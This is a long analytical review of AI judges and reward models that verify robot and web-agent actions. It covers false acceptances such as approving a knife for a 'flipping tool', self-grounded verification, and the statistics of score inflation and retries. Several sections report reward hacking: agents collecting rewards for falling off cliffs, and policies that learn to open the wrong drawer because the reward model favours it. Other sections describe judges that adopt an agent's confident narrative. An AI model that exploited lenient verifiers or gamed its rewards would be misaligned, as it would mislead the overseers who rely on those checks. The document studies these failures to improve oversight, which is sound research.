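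Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, and that this is why failed attempts ending with a confident claim of success fool them. The reliance is well supported, but the explanation is less certain because the judges became less accurate without the narrative. Each changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the figures for removing the agent's thoughts imply that about 6.7% of verdicts became wrong and 4.9% became right. The thoughts therefore helped the judges slightly more often than they misled them. These totals don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so the thoughts could still have made the judges more lenient.

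Reading the agent's text may even help judges catch wrong objects. On the hard subset, Sun and colleagues found that judges caught faulty planning and reasoning more often than mistakes in reading the screen, because the faulty reasoning appeared in the text. Likewise, the word "knife" in a plan is easier to catch than a blurry knife in a photograph, provided that the judge correctly treats a knife as the wrong object.

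More reasoning again barely improved the strongest judges. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same attempts. At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the attempts, but voting doesn't reveal which judge was right.

### Doubts that end in approval

The judges in FailBench received no text from the agent. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning behind the wrong verdicts, mostly from Gemma-4-31B, and found that it often identified the problem, but the judge still approved the attempt. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. After a failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning included the question of whether there was any reason to believe the robot had failed,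 followed by "No."

In their words, "Failure is treated as what must be proven." The judge also reported things that the recording did not show. In one attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty, but the judge wrote that the apple was clearly visible in it.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. So the errors don't come from too little reasoning, but the extra length may not have caused them either, since a difficult recording could lead to both longer reasoning and a wrong verdict.

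This comes from an informal reading of some of the errors, as does their impression that judges mostly catch wrong objects. Someone would also have to count the doubts in the correct verdicts to find out how often a named doubt leads to approval. The knife verdict doesn't show this pattern, because its rationale expresses no doubt about the knife.

Some robot judges lean towards rejection. Two of the specialised judges in FailBench, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, answered "failure" to almost everything. GPT-4o, which was lenient with computer tasks, rejected three quarters of the correct pairs in the CALVIN test. The direction of a judge's errors depends on the model, the material and probably the wording of the question, so an error rate from web tasks can't be assumed to apply to kitchen tasks.

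### Asking before looking

Andrade and colleagues' remedy is to make the judge describe a proper attempt before it sees the real one. They call this self-grounded verification. It has two steps:

1. The judge receives the task and a picture of the starting state, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task.
2. The judge receives the full attempt along with its own description, and gives a verdict.

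For the deodorant task, the description from the first step included sorting the results by price, checking the packaging for the word "killer" and going through the checkout. Given this description, the judge lowered its verdict to "partial success" because the agent had neither compared prices nor checked the packaging.

The true negative rate rose for all 14 models. GPT-5's went from 78% to 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 55% to 76% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 40% to 65%. Most judges also rejected a few more successes. The share of successes accepted fell from 94% to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 86% to 85% for GPT-5. Overall accuracy still rose by 4 to 14 points, so the judges had not merely become stricter.

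The order of the steps turned out to be essential. Andrade and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the description and the verdict in a single response, with the attempt already in view:

| Method, on the web tasks | Failures rejected | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47% | 90% |
| Description and verdict in one response | 49% | 90% |
| Description first, in a separate step | 71% | 84% |

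When the judge could already see the attempt, its description tended to match what the agent had done, which made the description useless as a standard. This is the best evidence that judges adopt an agent's interpretation. It also resembles the knife verdict, whose first sentence redefined the request to fit the proposed action.

The gain also comes more from the separation than from extra knowledge. Adding a web search tool to the ordinary judge didn't help, and a description from a weaker version of the same model worked nearly as well as the judge's own (69% of failures rejected). The judges often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it after seeing the attempt.

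Andrade and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm that had to fit an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a tool on it. The judge checked the scene every 20 time steps. It first predicted how the scene should look by that point, then compared its prediction with the current picture. If the robot was off track, the judge triggered the policy to generate a new sequence of movements.

In 50 attempts per condition, the robot completed both parts 12 times (24%) without a judge, 8 times (16%) with an ordinary judge and 16 times (32%) with the two-step judge. These results suggest that the two-step judge works better than the ordinary one, but its gain over having no judge could easily be chance. The task offers no choice of objects, so it doesn't test whether the method catches substitutions.

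### The two steps on the flipping tool

In the kitchen example, the judge would first receive only the instruction "During a cooking session, keep a clean flipping tool on a wooden table" and the opening image. It might write that a flipping tool is a spatula or turner, that it has to be clean and that it should end up on the wooden table. The judge would see "find a Knife" and the policy's rationale only after writing this description. It could still approve the knife, but only by contradicting what it wrote.

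Andrade and colleagues ask the judge how people usually accomplish a task, but this works only if the description identifies the tool. The judge could reasonably answer "find the flipping tool, pick it up, wash it and put it on the table", and the knife plan follows exactly those steps. For this kind of error, the first question should be which objects would satisfy the request.

If the model can't identify a flipping tool, it may also write "a knife" in the first step. The method would then make things worse, because the judge's own description would support the wrong object. A description from a different model could help. When Andrade and colleagues gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description written by Qwen3-VL or GPT-5, it rejected 70% of the failures, about the same as with its own description. With descriptions from all three models together, it rejected 76%.

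A description can also be too narrow. If the judge writes "spatula" and treats the word as a requirement, it may reject a fish slice that the user would have accepted. Similarly, on a web task where an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania was acceptable, the judge required the cheapest option across both states. The agent had already succeeded, but it ran out of steps trying to comply.

### Telling the explanations apart

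The same two steps could help to find out why the verifier accepted the knife. Researchers could ask the model what "flipping tool" means before it sees any action, and then ask for verdicts on "find a Knife" with and without the policy's rationale. The explanations predict different answers:

| If the verifier | Meaning of "flipping tool" | Knife without rationale | Knife with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
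| copies the policy's rationale | spatula | no | yes |
| takes its reading from the action | spatula | yes | yes |
| doesn't know the phrase | knife, or answers that vary | yes, or verdicts that vary | yes |

A general tendency to approve actions would produce the same answers as the second row. Researchers could distinguish this tendency from adopting the agent's reading by adding a search for something unrelated, such as a remote control. A judge with a strong tendency to approve would often accept that search too, while one that infers the instruction's meaning from the action should find it harder to describe a remote control as a flipping tool.

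Each question would need many samples, because a single answer could be a fluke. The test would also need several descriptions besides "flipping tool", since the model might have learned some and not others. The verifier was fine-tuned to judge actions, so it may answer a question about meaning badly even if it has the knowledge. Asking the original Qwen model the same questions would show whether the gap was there before the fine-tuning.

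## What does a false acceptance cost?

The effect of wrongly accepting the knife depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, it makes the robot's score slightly too high. If the verdict helps choose the next action, the robot may fetch the knife. If it serves as a reward, the robot becomes more likely to choose knives in future.

### Inflated scores

Suppose a robot really succeeds in a share S of its attempts. The judge approves most of those and some of the failures too, so the success rate it reports is:

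measured success = S × TPR + (1 − S) × (1 − TNR)

TPR is the true positive rate, the share of right attempts that the judge accepts, and TNR is the true negative rate. The second term is the contribution of false acceptances.

In Andrade and colleagues' tests on computer tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode accepted 92% of successes and 36% of failures. If a judge of robot actions had the same rates, a robot that succeeds 40% of the time would score 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.36, or about 58%. More than a third of its reported successes would be false.

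*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score can also be too low. With these rates, the two kinds of error cancel when the robot succeeds 82% of the time. Above that, false rejections outnumber false acceptances, so a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would score 89%. The judge also shrinks differences between robots, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 5.6.

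A judge can even rank two robots in the wrong order if the robots fail in different ways. For example, a judge might accept 92% of correct attempts, 10% of failed grasps and 60% of attempts that fetch the wrong object. Robot A succeeds half the time and otherwise fails to grasp the object, so it scores 51%. Robot B succeeds only 40% of the time and otherwise fetches the wrong object, but it scores 73%. The reward model Robometer had an even stronger bias of this kind in the drawer experiment, where a robot would have scored higher by switching from the correct drawer to the wrong one.

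If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true success rate:

S = (measured success + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. To use it, people have to label some attempts by hand and check how often the judge gets them right. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, where the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, it takes about 200 labelled cases to estimate the true rate to within about 5 points.

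*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For GPT-4o in the DROID test, the denominator is only 0.12 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would become an error of ten points in the corrected rate. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same for the new robot. They would change if the labelled failures were mostly dropped objects and the new robot's failures were mostly substitutions.

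### Five verdicts on a knife

When a judge chooses between actions, a false acceptance matters only if the wrong action outscores the right one. Suppose the policy proposes one search for a spatula and one for a knife, and the verifier gives five verdicts on each, as in VeGAS. Each verdict is a yes with probability 0.9 for the spatula and 0.5 for the knife. If X and Y are the numbers of yeses for the spatula and the knife, and the verdicts are independent, then:

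P(X = k) = C(5, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1⁵⁻ᵏ

P(Y = k) = C(5, k) · 0.5⁵

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the five verdicts. Adding up the combinations in which Y is larger than X shows that the knife wins outright 2.8% of the time. The two tie about 10% of the time, so if the robot settles ties at random, it looks for the knife in roughly 8% of cases. Repetition helps a lot here, because with a single verdict on each object the figure would be 30%.

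But this assumes that the verifier wavers over every knife. It might instead understand half of the descriptions perfectly and misread the other half every time. It would still accept 50% of the knives on average, but repetition would no longer help:

| Chance that the robot looks for the knife | 1 verdict | 5 verdicts | 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier wavers over every knife | 30% | 8% | under 1% |
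| Verifier always misreads half of the descriptions | 30% | 35% | 47% |

In the second row, extra verdicts make things worse. A misread knife always gets a perfect score, while the spatula has more chances to pick up a stray no. (This is generous to the verifier, since one that takes "flipping tool" to mean a knife would probably reject the spatula too.)

Real judges fall between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed verdicts from eight language models on answers to maths and science questions. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong maths answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong maths answers accepted from 51% to 53% and barely changed the share of problems solved. On the science questions, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1 to 5 points.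 A small labelled sample can show in advance whether extra verdicts are worth collecting.

The number of wrong candidates matters too. If 15 of VeGAS's 16 candidates were knife searches and one was a spatula search, even the wavering verifier would send the robot to a knife about 45% of the time, because any of the 15 could happen to get five yeses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Adding candidates can keep improving the result or eventually make it worse, depending on the two sets of scores.

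### The limits of trying again

Another way to use a judge is to let the robot keep trying until the judge accepts an attempt. If the judge were perfect, the robot would, given enough attempts, complete any task it can sometimes do. But if the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt, the robot stops with the task undone.

Iyengar derives a formula for this. If each attempt is right with probability p, the judge accepts it with probability s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR), which is the measured success rate again. The chance that the robot ends with a right result after at most N attempts is:

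(p × TPR / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of approved attempts that are right, and the second is the chance that the judge approves anything at all. More attempts increase only the second. For the robot that succeeds 40% of the time and the judge with a TPR of 0.92 and a TNR of 0.64, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 37% |
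| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 5 | 92% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 63% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown that such a ceiling exists. It used the short test suites that come with two sets of programming problems as verifiers, and a much more thorough suite to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the short tests but were wrong. Some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

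They also penalized false acceptances. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up earned nothing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Further attempts lowered the score because the models solved the easy problems early, and on the hard problems that remained, a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

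In the table, the robot's judge approves about 22 wrong results for every 37 right ones, so relying on it is worse than doing nothing if a wrong result does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. VeGAS always executes the top-scoring candidate, so it has no option to do nothing.

Andrade and colleagues directly observed how false acceptances affect retries. After each attempt at a web task, their agent received a verdict, wrote notes on what went wrong and tried again. Three rounds of this raised its success rate by up to 21 points when oracle scripts supplied the verdicts. With an ordinary language-model judge, the agent soon stopped improving, because a false acceptance left it with no errors to correct.

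In a task with several steps, a false acceptance can also end a step too early. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied robots in which a planner issues short commands and a success detector decides when to return control to the planner for the next one. The robots coped with moderate detection error, but high error reduced their success significantly. In the kitchen task, a false acceptance by such a detector would send the robot on to the sink with a knife in its gripper.

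### Is there a right action to choose?

Singhi and colleagues estimated that the policy's candidates on LangR included at least one right action in 68% of cases with two candidates, 79% with four and 89% with ten. Even with ten candidates, a perfect judge would have had to choose a wrong action in 11% of cases.

Since these figures rest on o3's verdicts, they could be inflated. When all ten candidates are wrong, a single false acceptance is enough to make the case count as covered. If o3 accepted 5% of wrong actions, independently each time, it would make at least one such mistake in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of those cases. The true coverage C would then satisfy

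0.894 = C + (1 − C) × 0.40

which gives about 82% instead of 89%. (This assumes that o3 never misses a case with a right candidate. If it sometimes does, the true figure is higher.)

The inflation grows with the number of candidates, because each one gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong action. If o3 accepted 10% of wrong actions, the true figures for two, four and ten candidates would be about 61%, 69% and 70%. Nearly all of the apparent gain from sampling more than four would come from the judge's errors. Nobody has published o3's false acceptance rate on these actions, so the inflation could be larger or negligible. Checking a few hundred of o3's verdicts by hand would give an estimate of that rate.

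### Rewards for the wrong object

When a judge selects training data, the next policy learns from the judge's false acceptances. In reinforcement learning the effect can build up, because the policy produces more of whatever the judge rewarded and the judge then rewards it again.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, that false rewards do more damage than missed ones. They trained agents to follow instructions in three games: a grid world, a two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft*, and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The reward was the cosine similarity between vectors for the agent's behaviour and the instruction. This measure does not distinguish well between instructions such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but call for different objects.

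On average, agents with these rewards scored 41% to 49% lower than agents rewarded only for exploring new places. They also did worse than agents that received no extra reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by corrupting an always-correct reward in two ways. One version left out x% of the deserved rewards, and the other kept them all but added a small undeserved reward at locations covering x% of the map. The undeserved rewards did more harm, but the comparison isn't quite even, because a map has many more locations than goals, so the same percentage adds far more false rewards than it removes true ones.

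Their remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous score with a one-time payment:

reward = max(1[similarity ≥ threshold] − f, 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The discount f is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model judged the same instruction fulfilled. If it judged "climb the ladder" fulfilled at 60% of time steps, the reward for that instruction would fall to 0.4. BiMI raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5 in the grid world and by 14% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the score fell by 15% in the *Minecraft*-like game. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their games, in which real rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the harm from false ones.

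Later work on robots supports the worry. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

Luo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice. They trained policies for the drawer task on different rewards, then ran some of them on a real robot arm. These are the percentages of attempts that ended in success or with the wrong drawer open:

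| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Simulator's true outcome | 31 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Robometer | 27 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23 | 26 | – | – |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures on the real robot, but anyone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the training worked.

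This can happen even if the reward model scores right drawers above wrong ones. When training penalises the policy for straying from its starting behaviour, the best policy it can reach gives each outcome the probability

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Suppose the robot starts with 17% right drawers, 14% wrong drawers and 69% attempts that achieve nothing, and that these score 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the new shares are 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong drawers become more common because they score far above the useless attempts that they replace.

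The result is worse when the wrong object competes directly with the right one. In the cube-stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would mislead Robometer, and in that arrangement training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%.

Imperfect rewards can still be very useful, though. In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from three sources and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

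| Source of reward | Moved the toy monkey | Opened the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller average errors produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83). Policies trained on a learned progress score, which gives partial credit, did nearly as well as those trained on true rewards and much better than those trained on a learned yes-or-no reward. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' preference for a single, cautious reward, though Lee and colleagues had trained their progress model on labelled attempts at the same tasks. RoboReward 8B was one of the two models that increased wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so a higher success rate doesn't rule out more wrong-object errors among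 the remaining failures.

Research on training language models to solve problems puts more weight on false rejections. *TinyV* (2025) reports that reducing them made training on maths faster and improved the final results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Training was slow at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, the model learns nothing in that domain.

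The kitchen equivalents would have quite different consequences. If a judge always rejected fish slices, the robot would merely learn to bring spatulas, but if the judge rejected every response to "flipping tool", the robot would get no better at such requests.

### When the wrong object is dangerous

In these experiments, all wrong objects count as equally bad, but in a home some are worse than others. A robot that brings a ladle instead of a spatula has to go back to the drawer. A knife left within a child's reach could injure someone, and drain cleaner brought in place of cooking oil could poison someone. The two bottles can look much the same, so confusing similar objects isn't always harmless. A judge with a low false acceptance rate could still be unsafe if its few mistakes involved knives and chemicals.

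A judge should accept an action when the probability that the action is right exceeds A / (A + R), where A is the loss from a false acceptance and R is the loss from a false rejection. For the ladle, the two losses might be equal, which would put the threshold at 50%. If the loss from a false acceptance were 19 times as large, the threshold would be 95%.

Whether a stricter judge is worth having also depends on the robot. Andrade and colleagues' two-step method made Gemini 2.5 Flash stricter. At its error rates with and without the method, 100 attempts would produce:

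| | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right 40% of the time, ordinary judge | 27 | 2 |
| Robot right 40% of the time, stricter judge | 14 | 5 |
| Robot right 95% of the time, ordinary judge | 2 | 6 |
| Robot right 95% of the time, stricter judge | 1 | 11 |

For the weaker robot, the stricter judge is better unless a false rejection is more than five times as bad as a false acceptance. For the stronger robot, the stricter judge is better only if a false acceptance is more than five times as bad as a false rejection, which would be reasonable to assume for a knife but not for a ladle.

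False rejections often do little harm because the agent can try again. When Andrade and colleagues used the stricter judge to supervise agents, it wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in most of these, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. The judge's correct rejections improved the outcome in 10% of tasks. But the agent needs a chance to retry. Iyengar found that when a software agent made only one attempt at each problem, filtering its work through a verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

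The harm from a false acceptance also depends on the step. A mistaken search for a knife is easy to reverse, so a lenient judge does little harm there. The judge could reasonably be stricter when the robot is about to hand the knife to someone. But a stricter judge isn't always safer. If someone asks the robot to turn off a burner and the judge keeps rejecting the right knob, the burner stays on.

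## What makes a judge reject a near miss?

Household datasets mostly record robots acting correctly, so a judge trained on them has few examples of wrong objects to learn from. One remedy is to add near misses, which are examples that are wrong in one small respect, such as a related but incorrect object. Other remedies keep the same training data but change how sure the judge has to be, what it looks at, or who decides the doubtful cases.

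### Inventing mistakes

Singhi and colleagues started with about 4,500 successful runs from LangR and 6,500 from ALFRED, and turned them into training data for their verifier in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 wrote a rationale for every action in each successful run.
2. o3 rewrote the run so that the agent made a plausible mistake. The instruction stayed the same.
3. o3 labelled every action in both versions as correct or incorrect, with reasons.
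4. The researchers drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions from the results and fine-tuned the verifier on them.

Swapping an object for a similar one, such as an orange for an apple, was only one kind of mistake on the list. The agent could also put something in a microwave without opening it, wash things in the wrong order, confuse two instances of the same object or complete only half of the instruction. The prompt calls skipped preconditions, like the unopened microwave, "quite important". Singhi and colleagues don't report how many of the invented mistakes involved the wrong object.

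The labels depend on what happened earlier in the run. In the example where the agent takes a wine bottle instead of a vase, o3 marked all four actions as incorrect, even though the third, a search for a dining table, would have been correct if the agent had been holding the vase. In the example where the agent goes after a baseball bat instead of a tennis racket, o3 marked the later search for a lamp as correct, because the instruction also asked for the lamp to be on. The verifier therefore had to learn which later actions a wrong object makes incorrect.

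### Did the invented mistakes help?

These are the average percentages of tasks the robot completed. In each row, the policy and the verifier come from the same base model.

| | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65 | 64 | 71 |
| EB-ALFRED, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| EB-ALFRED, Gemma-3-4B | 48 | 48 | 51 |

The untrained verifier also chose from 16 candidates, so the extra candidates alone can't explain the gain. The trained verifier still raised success on LangR to 69% when Singhi and colleagues replaced o3 with Qwen3-VL-8B, a much cheaper model, for the training data.

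They conclude that general-purpose models don't work as verifiers without special training. Their experiments support this for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. But they didn't test a large model without that training, and the strongest general-purpose judges of computer tasks reject nearly 90% of failures.

Most of the improvement came from long tasks. On LangR, success at rearranging three objects rose from 64% to 82%, and on EB-ALFRED's longest tasks it rose from 22% to 34%. Success rose by only 3 and 2 points on the two kinds of LangR instruction that describe an object instead of naming it. The training apparently improved the verifier's ability to keep track of a task more than its ability to tell objects apart.

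The fall from 48% to 41% on the EB-ALFRED tasks that identify objects by appearance was almost the same in three repeated runs, but all three used the same 50 tasks, so the fall might not appear with a different set. The Gemma pair also did slightly worse on these tasks (53% instead of 56%), although that is within the variation between runs. The three larger policies all did better with the Qwen verifier, so the verifier isn't generally harmful on such instructions.

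The verifier accepted the knife despite this training. One likely reason is that it learned from the invented mistakes to compare names. In all four training examples that Singhi and colleagues print, the instruction names its objects: a cleanser, a plum and a plate, a tennis racket, and a glass vase. A verifier can learn to reject the wrong object in these examples by comparing the name in the action with the name in the instruction. That comparison rules out a ladle when the instruction says "spoon", but it doesn't help when the instruction describes the object as a "flipping tool". The rewordings that Yang and colleagues produced with GPT-4o belong to the test tasks, so the verifier probably saw few such descriptions in training.

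An easy test would be to take the same invented mistakes, have a language model replace the object names in the instructions with descriptions of what the objects are for, and train a second verifier on the rewritten examples. If the second verifier rejected more knives without rejecting more spatulas, the problem was a gap in the original training data.

### Keeping the video and changing the command

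In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues created near misses by pairing videos of successful attempts with new commands that the robot had not fully carried out. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut some videos short, before the robot finished.

GPT-5 mini described each video and planned commands that the video would satisfy to different degrees, from 1 (no success) to 4 (nearly complete). A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the commands, and GPT-5 mini then checked them. The videos paired with these commands, the original successes, and a set of human-scored attempts called RoboArena made up 45,072 training examples.

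The planning prompt required the commands closest to success, those for scores 3 and 4, to refer to the same object as the original command. A score of 1 could mean that the robot had handled "a completely different object". So most of the subtle errors in the data concern where an object ended up, and the wrong objects needn't resemble the right ones. For the VeGAS data, by contrast, o3 had to choose a related object.

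The checking prompt was also stricter about names than the rule that accepts either a floor lamp or a desk lamp. It told GPT-5 mini to reject a description that called a piece of toy cheese a "sandwich slice", but to allow "towel" for "cloth" if the colour and position matched.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the added failures by training the 4-billion-parameter version of their model on different mixtures of data. The numbers are the average distance between the model's score and the correct one, so lower is better.

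| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL-4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed commands | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed commands and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the added failures made the model perform worse than the original on the full benchmark. Outside RoboArena, its training data contained only successes, which would bias it toward high scores. Changing the commands reversed most of this decline, and shortening the videos helped further.

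On the RoboArena attempts, however, the added failures made almost no difference. Those attempts failed naturally, while most of the other failures in the benchmark came from the same procedure as the training failures. People checked every test example, so the labels should be sound, but the table is little evidence that the artificial failures helped the model recognise natural ones.

Lee and colleagues don't report a separate result for wrong objects. But in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter version was one of the two reward models that made a robot open the wrong drawer more often.

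### Collecting real failures

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four ways of obtaining failed attempts. The most expensive was to guide a robot's arm by hand through a failure and then replay the movement on camera. The other three were to record a policy's own attempts, film people failing at the task with their bare hands, and script failures in a simulated copy of the scene.

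They used each kind of failure to adapt Robometer, the reward model that accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts in Luo and colleagues' test, and then trained a robot on three tasks with each adapted version. After training, the robot succeeded in an average of 40% of attempts with the original Robometer and 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions. Failures guided by hand gave the highest average, but each average comes from 60 attempts, so the differences between the four sources of failures could be due to chance.

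The largest problem they corrected was in a cup-stacking task. The original Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training on those scores cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. The knife case may have a similar explanation, with the judge relying on whether the scene looks right and giving too little weight to what the robot does in it.

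More examples didn't always help. Ten of the policy's own attempts per task improved Robometer about as much as five attempts guided by hand (four failures and a success), but twenty made it worse than no adaptation. Robometer also trained longer on the larger sets, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues can't say whether the extra examples or the extra training caused the decline.

None of this tests object substitution. The simulated failures came from seven scripted disturbances, such as failing to grip, letting go early or missing the target, none of which swaps the object. The other three sources have no separate result for wrong objects. A person also supplied the final success label during the robot's training, so Robometer was never the only judge of whether an attempt had succeeded.

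### Judges that got worse

Navasardyan and colleagues compared five judges fine-tuned to detect robot failures with the general-purpose models they came from. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns cover bdv2fail, the part of FailBench in which half the failures involve a wrong object.

| Judge | All sources: tuned | All sources: original | bdv2fail: tuned | bdv2fail: original |
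|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

All five did worse than their original models across all sources, though Guardian and FailSense nearly matched theirs. Guardian came that close because of two sources from its own developers. Without those, it scores 0.596 and its original model scores 0.639.

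Guardian did much better on bdv2fail than its original model. It had been trained on swapped objects in recordings from the same collection, so near-miss training evidently can work when the test resembles the training data. FailSense, which was trained on recordings paired with the wrong instruction, also improved, but with only 100 attempts, the gain could be chance.

RoboReward's result is harder to explain. It scored close to chance on bdv2fail, even though its training data included 3,826 examples from the collection behind bdv2fail, some with changed commands. The format may have been the problem, because RoboReward learned from whole videos and bdv2fail supplies only a first and a last image. On the 100 clips that FailBench includes from RoboReward's own benchmark, RoboReward tied with its original model at 0.71. But those clips all had scores of 2, 3 or 5. FailBench left out the clips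 with a score of 1, in which the robot often handles an entirely different object and training on changed commands should have helped most.

Training on failures can also produce a judge that rejects almost everything, as RoboFAC shows. It rejected all 30 failures from its own source, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored nearly as well. Such a judge would stop the robot every time it chose the knife, but also almost every time it correctly chose the spatula. Using equal numbers of right and wrong examples, as in the VeGAS data, removes the advantage of rejecting everything.

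These results don't contradict those of Singhi and colleagues. Their verifier worked in the same two simulators it was trained in, though with new rooms and instructions, while FailBench moves each judge to other robots, cameras and laboratories. Near-miss training seems reasonable for a judge that will stay in one kind of setting, provided someone retests it after any move.

### Requiring a more confident yes

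Researchers can also make a judge stricter without new examples of failure by using the probability it gives to "yes" instead of only the word itself.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to filter training data for a robot arm. A video model generated 500 imagined attempts per task, and the robot learned from the ones that the judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, classed as successful. When the judge answered only yes or no, it accepted too many failures. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. The researchers then accepted an attempt only if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and they report that false acceptances dropped significantly.

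With only 18 failures, the new error rate would be a rough estimate even if it dropped a lot. A higher threshold also can't recover the successes that the judge already rejected, and it will usually make the judge reject more. This matters little in VLAW, where the video model can always generate more attempts, but it matters more for a robot with only a few actions to choose from.

Guo and colleagues raised the robot's average success rate from 46% to 86.8% over two rounds of training, but they didn't train a robot without the threshold, so we don't know how much the threshold contributed. One of their five tasks was to stack a block of one named colour on another, which makes wrong-object errors possible. They don't report how many of the 8 false acceptances involved the wrong object.

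For VeGAS, the simplest equivalent would be a minimum score. Suppose the robot could execute an action only if at least four of the five verdicts were yes. If the verifier said yes to the spatula 90% of the time, and wavered over the knife and said yes half the time, then:

P(spatula passes) = 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.92

P(knife passes) = 5(0.5)⁵ + (0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.19

This would work well for a verifier whose answers vary, but if the verifier always interprets "flipping tool" as a knife, the knife gets five yeses and always passes.

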